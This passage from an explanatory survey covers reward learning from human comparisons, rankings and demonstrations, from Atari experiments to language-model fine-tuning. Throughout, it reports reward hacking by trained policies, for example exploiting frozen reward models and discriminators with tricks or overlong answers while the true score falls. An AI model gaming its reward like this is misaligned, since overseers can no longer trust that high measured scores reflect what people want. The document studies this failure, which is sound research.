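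Much of the remaining trouble came from well-meant judgements by the annotators. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the player hit the ball, so the learner sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the learner became passive.

These reward models accurately captured what the annotators preferred in clips of 1.7 seconds. But the annotators presumably wanted the learner to win at Pong, and preferred a hit because hits usually lead to winning. A comparison of short clips reflects both what a person wants and what the person believes will lead to it, and the reward model cannot separate the two.

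### Learning from ranked failures

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that fits a reward model to a handful of bad demonstrations ranked from worst to best, using the Bradley–Terry loss. It then trains a policy on the learned reward. Because the demonstrations are ranked beforehand, nobody has to answer questions during training.

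Suppose a person in the living room makes three careless walks to the door, stepping on the rug three times, twice and once. A clone will also step on the rug. An IRL method that treats the walks as nearly optimal will infer that the person hardly minds stepping on it. If the person also ranks the walks, the machine learns that each extra step on the rug made a walk worse. A reward that subtracts the same amount for every such step then ranks the detour around the rug, which the person never demonstrated, above all three walks.

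The ranking also rules out the zero reward that was a problem for Ng and Russell. A zero reward gives each walk in a pair a 50% chance of being the better one, for a loss of about 0.69, and any reward that puts the walks in the right order has a lower loss. Syed and Schapire's program outperformed bad drivers because it was given information about which features were good, whereas T-REX learns this from the ranking.

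T-REX still has to assume that the trend continues, because a person who thinks exactly one muddy step is ideal would rank the three walks in the same order. Only an experiment can check whether its network extends the pattern sensibly.

Brown and colleagues made 12 demonstrations for each of eight Atari games by recording a program at different stages of its training. They ranked the demonstrations by true score. In a second test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared them. The reward model's only input was the screen, with the score blacked out. The table compares T-REX with GAIL and with a form of behavioral cloning that doesn't require the demonstrator's actions.

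| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | −21 | −21 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 0 | 0 |
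| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. The workers agreed with the true order on 59% to 88% of pairs. Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs, fewer than the thousands of comparisons that Ibarz and colleagues used, but T-REX cuts many short clips out of each pair.

A high score doesn't always mean that the reward model has learned the goal. In Q\*bert, its predictions for new runs matched the true scores poorly, and the policy got its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. In Pong, the model learned to reward long games, which avoided heavy defeats without leading to clear wins. The reported scores are also higher than a typical run would give, since Brown and colleagues report the best of three training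 runs. And when they chose clips from two demonstrations to compare, the clip from the better one never started earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. This encourages the model to treat later stages of a game as better, which is often true in Atari games, but the designer supplied that information.

On simulated robots, T-REX's results depended on how well the trend in the demonstrations continued beyond the best one. When trained with T-REX on nine poor demonstrations, the best of which travelled 3.7 units, the Hopper travelled 15.1, close to the 15.9 it reached when trained on the true reward. But the four-legged Ant travelled only 7.3 when trained on better demonstrations, the best of which travelled 54.6.

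Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on recordings of human novices playing five games, ranked by score. It beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball but scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. They also tried ranking a learning program's runs by the order in which it produced them, assuming that later runs were better. On most of the robot tasks, this worked about as well as the true ranking, so a machine may be able to learn a goal by watching someone get better at pursuing it.

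### What happened when the reward model stopped learning

Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons before the policy had learned anything. In Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The early clips had shown nothing like this, so the reward model had not been trained to rate such rallies poorly.

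Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward model from a successful run and trained a new learner on it from scratch. The new learner was not significantly better than the original in any of the nine games, even though it had the finished model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it was much worse. The predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed, because the learner had found behaviour to which the model wrongly assigned high reward. In the original run, an annotator would have seen such behaviour in the next batch of clips and marked it down.

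They concluded that keeping a person in the loop is effective against this problem in Atari games. That is right about the policy, but we can infer little from it about the reward model. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found the same failure in small artificial tasks and in robot control, and argue that researchers should routinely test a learned reward by training new policies on it. If a reward model works only for the policy trained alongside it, the comparisons have guided that policy well without recovering the person's goal.

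In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what makes a reward model go wrong. Irrelevant features that correlate with good behaviour, mistakes in the stated preferences and information hidden from the learner all made the problem worse. Training on the faulty reward then led the policy into situations the comparisons had not covered, where the predicted reward was high and the true reward low. Similar failures occur in language models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

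### How much optimization is too much?

Having people judge the true quality of thousands of outputs is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they defined as the truth. They used it to label pairs of a language model's answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. Then they optimized the answers against a smaller model and tracked the gold score.

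They measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. In "best-of-n" sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the small model scores highest. The gold score then follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β here are constants fitted to the data. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

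Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The common precaution of penalizing movement away from the original language model worked no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Simple noise can't explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the small model's score is the true score plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of predicted reward brings half a point of true reward on average, so the true reward still rises. For it to fall, the errors must be worse among the answers that optimization finds.

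Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the amount of safe optimization depends on the number of comparisons, M. They derive that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. When data is the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. Allowing K to grow faster than log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization. The derivation treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside the pair. Real reward models do generalize, but the formula still fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model closely.

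Both experiments used a model as the judge. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) used some human labels, and tested a simulated robot arm that has to open a drawer. At each step, a planner tries 256 variations on what a cloned policy would do, scores them with a reward model, and acts on an average weighted towards the high scorers. The cloned policy by itself opened the drawer in all 10 runs. With a reward model trained on 300 human comparisons, a planner that favoured high scores only weakly also succeeded every time, but one that favoured them strongly failed in all 20 runs. In recorded runs, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

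The usual checks didn't reveal the problem. The human labels were correct for 97.6% of the pairs on which the person had expressed a preference, and the reward model correctly predicted 97% of the labels it hadn't seen. Bakshi and Bose trace the failure to 55 pairs that the person had called ties. The planner opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when they put all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when they used only the other 245. The planner's 256 options are very similar, so it depends on the fine distinctions that the person couldn't make.

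They also prove a limit on what such a planner can rely on. If σₑ is the spread of the reward model's errors across the N options, and the planner averages equally over the k that score highest, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{predicted gain} - \sigma_e \sqrt{N/k - 1}$$

For the single best of 256 options, the square root is about 16. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best option typically scores about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. Improvement is therefore guaranteed only if the spread of the errors is below roughly 18% of the spread of the scores. This is a worst case, and in a window-opening task, hard search helped with every set of labels tested.

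Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more than the other remedies tested. With 500 comparisons made by a program, hard search on the drawer task earned an average of 504. When half of the 500 comparisons came from runs of the planner, it earned 834, still a little less than the cloned policy's 898. Two people provided all the human labels, so the exact figures may not hold for others. But Christiano and colleagues had already built this remedy into their loop in 2017.

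Even when feedback is collected during training, the reward may not stay reliable afterwards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method that uses feedback to correct a flawed reward. New policies trained on the corrected rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose monitoring. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

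### Do rewards learned from demonstrations fail in the same way?

Rewards learned from demonstrations can also fail, because an expert visits only a small part of what is possible and the learned reward is a guess everywhere else. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, describe how such rewards pick up accidental patterns in the data, so that policies trained on them fail when the environment changes. This can happen even when the labels are perfect. In an example from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a network trained on the true rewards along an expert's path matched them closely but relied on an incidental cue. In a modified task, it would have sent an agent towards an object that destroys the goal.

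Adversarial imitation partly protects against reward hacking during training. When the learner finds a new trick, the discriminator is trained to distinguish it from the expert's behaviour and lowers its reward, without anyone having to label a clip. The learner also has nothing more to gain once it matches the expert. A reward learned from comparisons or rankings has no such limit, which is how T-REX could play Breakout seven times as well as its best demonstration. It is also why a learner can keep raising the predicted reward long after the true reward has started to fall.

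The defence ends when the discriminator stops learning. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) found that IRL could train an agent successfully yet produce a reward that failed to teach a new agent the same behaviour. This failure isn't inevitable, since AIRL's state-only reward trained new policies in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, though later tests of AIRL were less favourable. Glazer and colleagues got a reusable reward by learning from several tasks at once. They gave each task its own simple reward and had the program learn one shared reward for how the agent should behave in all of them, which makes the shared reward less likely to fit only one agent's habits.

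## Example answers and ranked answers in training language models

A company that trains a language model can pay people to write good answers to questions, or to rank the model's answers. The answers people write are demonstrations, and the rankings are comparisons. Developers commonly use both, but several research groups have tried to learn a reward from demonstrations alone.

### Fine-tuning as imitation

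A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a Markov decision process. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the written answers. For a question x and an answer y, it minimizes

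$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_{<t} is the part of the answer before token t. If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36 and the loss is about 1.02. This is behavioural cloning with the log loss. The formula doesn't distinguish tokens that matter from tokens that don't, so getting a date wrong can cost the model no more than choosing an unusual synonym.

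Text is an easier setting than robotics in some ways. The result of each action is known in advance, because the new token is added to the end of the text. The model can practise by writing answers, without needing a simulator or breaking anything. This still takes time: for a model of about 3 billion parameters, Wulfmeier and colleagues measured 1.8 seconds to write a batch of answers, compared with 1.0 second for an ordinary fine-tuning step.

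Practice may also teach a language model less than it teaches a robot. A robot that drifts off the expert's path can steer back to it, but a language model can't remove a wrong word it has written. It can only add a correction, and polished answers rarely contain corrections. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is why practice barely improved their models' scores, although it made the answers more varied.

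Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) note in their tutorial, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, that the expert giving the demonstrations is sometimes a larger model that already gives good answers, rather than a person. Much of the research below uses a model as the expert, so even when a method reproduces the expert very well, we may learn little about people.

### What rankings added to InstructGPT

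In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how they turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, and often didn't do what its users asked. About 40 contractors supplied most of the human data, and the training had three stages:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on written answers to about 13,000 prompts.
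2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the resulting pairs.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model to earn more predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The loss for each pair is the Bradley–Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used for comparisons between clips of robots.

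Human judges then compared the models on prompts from OpenAI's customers. Plain GPT-3 did worst. Adding worked examples to its prompt helped, fine-tuning on the demonstrations helped more, and reinforcement learning on the rankings improved it further. Judges preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. These percentages reflect training on both the demonstrations and the rankings, so they overstate what the rankings added.

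During fine-tuning, the model was already getting worse at predicting unseen written answers after one pass through the demonstrations. The researchers still trained it for 16 passes because the reward model's scores and the human ratings kept improving. A model can therefore get worse at predicting what people write while producing answers they like more, which bears on whether copying people is the same as giving them what they want.

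Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who has to write to a professor about a late assignment. A demonstration is one polite message. A comparison adds a curt message and marks it as worse. A model can't learn from the polite message alone that the curt one is worse. But reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes writes, so it needs a reasonable starting point, which demonstrations provide, as they did in Montezuma's Revenge.

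### Using the model's own answers as the bad examples

A set of demonstrations has no rejected answers. Researchers can supply them by having the model answer the same questions and treating its answers as the worse ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, derive this idea from maximum entropy IRL. They assume that the expert maximizes a reward r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from a reference model, π_ref. The best policy is then

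$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Here β is a penalty, so a larger β makes the choices less decisive.) To find the reward that makes the demonstrated answers most probable, they follow the gradient

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(E_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla r(x,y)\big] - E_{\pi_r}\big[\nabla r(x,\tilde y)\big]\Big)$$

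in which ỹ is an answer that the model wrote. Each step raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers the reward of the model's. The gradient for the taxi drivers had the same form, with the expert's feature totals minus the model's.

The reference model also keeps the policy from becoming too extreme. Suppose a question has three possible answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the only demonstration is the third answer. Fine-tuning for long enough raises the third answer's probability to 100%. If rewards can range only from 0 to 2β, IRL gives it about 79% and leaves the others about 11% each. This is useful if the other answers are also good, which we can't tell from a single demonstration.

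Li and colleagues tested two algorithms. One trains a separate reward model and then a policy. The other borrows a shortcut from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for π_r gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when we compare two answers. The language model can therefore serve as its own reward model. Training raises this ratio for the expert's answers relative to the model's own answers.

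In one test, they trained only on the preferred answers from a dataset of ranked answers. On new pairs, a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one, while both of their algorithms favoured the preferred answer. But language models wrote the answers in the dataset and people chose between them, so human comparisons had already selected the "demonstrations", which weakens the result as evidence that demonstrations can reveal preferences. In another experiment, the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best 10,000 answers for training and to judge the results.

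The second algorithm raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six standard tests from 59.48% to 61.03%. SPIN, an earlier method that is a special case of this algorithm in which the model writes new answers less often, reached 61.02%. Five of the six scores rose, including truthfulness and school mathematics, but the score for general knowledge fell by about a point. The model was trained on dialogues that ChatGPT had written. The gains suggest that contrasting a model's answers with an expert's can teach it more than copying the expert can, but the tests measure knowledge and reasoning, not whether people like the answers.

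### A reward hidden in ordinary fine-tuning

Wulfmeier and colleagues avoid writing new answers during training. Their version of a method called IQLearn adds one term to the fine-tuning loss. For each token of a demonstration, it minimizes

$$\lambda\big(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma v(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning objective, which is all that remains when λ is zero. The bracket is the reward, up to a scale factor, under which the model's choice of token would make sense, and v is the value of the text so far. Squaring the bracket penalizes large rewards, much as Ng and Russell's linear program did.

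The method needs no extra network. At each position, a language model computes a score for every token and turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary fine-tuning does not use their overall level. IQLearn uses that level as v and ties it to the level at the next position, which lets information about later tokens influence earlier ones.

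They tested this on summaries, mathematics problems and translation. IQLearn improved the scores slightly and the variety of the answers more. For the smallest model, an IQLearn training step took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for plain fine-tuning. A GAIL step took 451 milliseconds, plus about 443 to generate the answers it needs. GAIL also had to start from a fine-tuned model, and with one family of models the researchers could hardly keep it stable.

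To find out what the learned reward had captured, they used it to score the model's answers and checked whether the ranking agreed with standard measures of quality. This test used a version of the method in which about a tenth of the training data came from the model itself. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Task | Measure of quality | IQLearn reward | Plain fine-tuning |
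|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts | Word overlap with a reference summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| English–German translation | Overlap with a reference translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics | Correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The learned reward agrees best with measures of how closely a text resembles a reference, and much less with whether an answer is right. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that correctness is hard to learn as a reward because it depends on a few tokens at the end of a solution. This explains the low agreement well, but it is still a problem for a student who wants the right answer, since a wrong solution can contain most of the same text as a correct one.

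### Imitating a stronger chatbot

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the adversarial approach to distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and outsiders can see its answers but not its probabilities. The usual method fine-tunes the student on those answers. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), also trains a discriminator to score the teacher's answer higher than the student's. The score given to the student's answer is the student's reward, and the discriminator keeps learning as the student improves.

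The researchers trained five student models on 200,000 prompts and had another model, GPT-4o, score the answers. The table shows the results for three of the student models on 500 new prompts.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

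Human judges agreed that GAD was better. It won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30% in almost every match-up. On other sets of prompts, fine-tuning barely raised scores and sometimes lowered them, while GAD improved the scores of every student model.

The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, slightly less than the largest student, which has 14 billion parameters. A model that size is unlikely to be as capable as GPT-5-Chat, so the score probably reflects how an everyday answer reads more than what a model knows or can work out. Chi and colleagues also chose which version of each student to report partly by its GPT-4o score, which favours versions that suit this judge.

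The researchers found that the fine-tuned student reused more of the teacher's short word sequences than the GAD student did, even though the fine-tuned student's answers scored lower. They conclude that GAD better captures the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics". Capturing style is an improvement on copying phrases, but style still concerns how the expert's text looks. The discriminator is rewarded for detecting any difference between teacher and student, whether in accuracy, tone or layout.

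When they trained a discriminator beforehand and then froze it, the student learned to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. They saw no such failure over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. A follow-up paper, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), notes that the reward depends on which of the student's answers the discriminator was trained on. It proposes keeping older answers in the comparison to make the reward more stable, as AIRL did with samples from earlier rounds.

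### A reward with eight named features

A discriminator built from a language model outputs scores without an explanation. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that restricts the discriminator to eight features so that a person can inspect the reward. Two features are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five describe the answer's mix of topics, and the last is its length. The discriminator is a logistic regression on the features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. It estimates the probability D that an answer came from the expert, and the reward is log D.

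The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, despite the paper's title. It answered 2,000 prompts twice, once for adults and once, under stricter instructions, for children. A 3-billion-parameter model learned from these demonstrations to answer both audiences, with a separate reward for each. A different language model then compared the answers of each trained version with those of the original 3-billion-parameter model on 400 new prompts for each audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and Wiliński and colleagues left out the pairs where its preference changed with the order. The table gives the share of the remaining comparisons that each trained model won.

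| Training method | Starting from the original model | Starting after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, with the expert's answers as the preferred ones | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximizing helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED did worse than fine-tuning when used alone. Using it after fine-tuning improved the results, but its lead over DPO was small and the confidence intervals overlap. With only 500 demonstrations, however, PARED had a win rate of 64.6% without fine-tuning and 65.5% after it, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning alone.

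The third row tests whether the demonstrations added anything to the reward beyond the two quality scores. For this student they apparently did, since maximizing the scores made the fine-tuned model worse. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma, a student from another family, maximizing the scores after fine-tuning had a win rate of 75.9%, compared with only 61.8% for PARED. The scores come from a model that can already judge helpfulness to some degree, so the features contained part of the goal before PARED used any demonstrations. Syed and Schapire's driving program had a similar advantage when they specified which features were good.

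Inspecting the weights showed that the discriminator used length as a shortcut. It had given length a positive weight, so longer answers tended to earn a higher reward. When Wiliński and colleagues froze the discriminator, the fine-tuned student's average answer length rose from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. In the reward for adults, ignoring the products with other features, an increase of that size multiplies the odds that an answer counts as the expert's by more than 10. The discriminator ended up rating the student's answers as more expert-like than the expert's own, and the student's win rate was only 58.1%. With a discriminator that kept learning, the length stayed near 648 tokens.

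They also tried removing length from the features. The frozen reward did almost as well as the one that kept learning, 83.7% against 84.6% after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, removing length raised the win rate from 72.1% to 84.6%. Removing this one misleading feature therefore helped more than switching between most of the training methods in the table.

After fine-tuning with PARED, the model's answers were also further from the demonstrations than before, measured across all eight features, so closer imitation can't explain the higher win rate. The increase may come from the quality scores or from the judge's stylistic preferences, which Wiliński and colleagues mention as a possible influence. The reward is easy to read, but it can represent only what its features describe, and nobody has compared it with the wishes of actual adults and children.

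### Learning to reason from finished solutions

Checking the work is a good way to tell an expert from a student when the expert is right and the student is often wrong. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses this to teach a model to reason. Textbooks and online forums contain many solutions but seldom the thinking that led to them. A model that reasons before answering could reach the same solution by countless lines of thought, so nobody can compute the solution's total probability and raise it directly.

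Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), rewards the model for a final answer that could pass for the expert's, regardless of how the model reached it. A critic sees the question and two answers, one from the expert and one from the model, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. The critic and the answering model are the same network with different instructions, and both can reason before responding. The critic is rewarded for picking the expert's answer, the model is rewarded when the critic picks the model's answer instead, and both get part of the reward for a tie. Without ties, the critic would have to guess at random once the answers were equally good, and the reward would become noise.

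The experiments covered three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one answer is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems, and in the third task the model writes a poem on request. The table shows accuracy on the first two tasks and, for poetry, how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
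|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Rewarding thoughts that make the expert's answer more probable | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On Countdown, RARO performed almost as well as a model trained with a program that checks every answer. It had learned to recover from mistakes by trying a combination and going back when the result was too high, although the demonstrations contained no such search. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% to 61.3% when the limit on its reasoning was raised from 256 tokens to 4,096, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7%.

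The critic was also useful outside training. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose one through a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. The answers all came from the same model, so a critic that recognized only the expert's style would have had little basis for choosing among them. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a reward learned from demonstrations had captured something people want, in this case a correct solution.

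The critic still needed to be trained on a wide range of the model's answers. Removing the store of old answers from its training lowered accuracy on the same task from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop from removing any component.

The method was designed for tasks like poetry, but the evidence there is weaker. A poem has no arithmetic to check, so the critic may rely on whatever distinguishes the expert's poems, such as their length, layout or word choice. When GPT-5 was told to judge literary quality and how well each poem followed the request, it preferred RARO's poems to the expert's a quarter of the time. That is a large improvement on 5.9%, but it is based on another language model's judgements. Cai and colleagues list a more interpretable reward among their aims for future work.

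### Why can a detour through a reward help?

Training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning to train a policy often gives better results than DPO, which learns from the same comparisons in one step. Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why the extra step helps, given that reinforcement learning adds no new human judgements. Whatever the policy learns about people's preferences must already be in the comparisons.

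In one idealized case, fitting a reward model first and then training the language model on it gives the same result as DPO. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the rewards of the form β log(π/π_ref), where π is a policy the language model can represent. Fitting the reward to the comparisons then means choosing the π that fits them best, as DPO does. The best policy for that reward is π itself, so the two steps produce the same policy as DPO if both succeed completely.

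They find most support for an explanation based on the gap between generating and verifying. In many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than producing one. For example, it is easy to check that (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4 equals 24, but harder to find that expression when given only the numbers 7, 8, 8 and 4. Learning a simple rule for judging answers takes fewer examples than learning a complicated rule for writing them. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO searches all the policies the model could represent. That set is much larger, so DPO needs more data.

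The argument holds only if judging an answer is simpler than writing one. In the paper's experiments, the advantage disappeared when judging was no simpler, for example when the task was to write a two-word summary. The reward model must also learn the simple rule from the data it has, and reinforcement learning must find a policy that scores well under that rule. Even then, the policy may move to answers for which the learned rule is wrong, as the work on over-optimization found.

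Swamy and colleagues' argument is about comparisons, but a similar one may explain RARO's results. On Countdown, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, learning through a critic beat fine-tuning by almost 14 percentage points. The same preference for simple rules also causes a problem when the data are demonstrations. "Longer answers are the expert's" is an even simpler rule than "correct answers are the expert's", and the frozen discriminators in GAD and PARED both led to answers that were far too long. People comparing answers can reject a long, empty one, but when the data are only demonstrations, no one sees such an answer until the model starts to write it.

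### Demonstrations, rankings and checks together

Developers can combine different kinds of evidence. Zeng and colleagues' 2026 tutorial still presents InstructGPT's sequence as the standard one, with demonstrations first, then a reward model trained on comparisons, then reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, developers also use rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether the final number is right or the code passes its tests. Cai and colleagues call this the standard way to train models to reason.

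The Chinese company DeepSeek combined demonstrations, preferences and checkable rewards to train its R1 model, according to its 2025 report. It first trained a version with checkable rewards and no demonstrations. That version learned to reason well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand worked examples before using checkable rewards. It then had the model write many solutions, kept the good ones, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of them together with 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing. A final round of reinforcement learning used checkable rewards for reasoning problems, and reward models trained on preferences to judge helpfulness and harmlessness.

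The demonstrations in this recipe mostly taught R1 how to present its work, while automatic checks trained it to get the answer right. Preferences covered what no program could check. By the second round of fine-tuning, the model itself had written most of the answers used as expert demonstrations. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for the reasoning problems because it expected the policy to exploit them.

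A checkable reward can have loopholes too, since code may pass its tests and still be badly written. Damani and co-authors introduced a method called VARL in 2026 to deal with this, as Wiliński and colleagues describe. An answer must first pass the check, and a discriminator trained on human demonstrations then scores how it was done. When the discriminator was given whole stories, the policy exploited their length and training became unstable. Training was steadier when the discriminator was given only a summary of each story's features.

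## Demonstrators who make mistakes and demonstrators who teach

A chess player captures a pawn instead of defending her king, and her opponent checkmates her on the next move. Anyone watching would assume that she wanted to win and overlooked the threat. An IRL program that assumes perfect play instead infers that she would rather lose, or have the pawn, than win. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for occasional mistakes, but if she repeatedly overlooks the same threat, it too will treat the mistake as a preference.

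### Five explanations for a lost game

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a machine could infer if it assumed nothing about how well people pursue their goals. They model a person as a reward, R, and a planner, p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. The machine observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

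Every planner has a reverse, −p, which acts as p would if all the rewards had the opposite sign. Reversing the planner and the reward together therefore leaves the behaviour unchanged:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

At least five explanations fit the chess player's moves:

| Her goal | How she chooses moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Tries to win, but overlooks some threats |
| To lose | Tries to lose, but gets it backwards and plays like someone trying to win who overlooks some threats |
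| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly: always picks the move she likes best |
| To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Perversely: always picks the move she likes least |
| None | Follows a fixed rule that takes no account of any goal |

The table omits the explanation that the player is skilled and wants to lose. It fits the one lost game, but she also beats beginners, which a skilled player trying to lose would not do. Further games can't rule out any of the five explanations in the table, because all five correctly predict her move in every position. Amin and Singh could learn more about an agent by moving the walls of its maze, but only because they assumed it always took the best path.

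Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy.

This matters for a machine that has to act on its conclusion. The machine's regret is the value it loses by following a policy π instead of the best policy for the true reward. Reversing the sign of a reward also reverses the sign of every policy's value, so for any policy

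$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}$$

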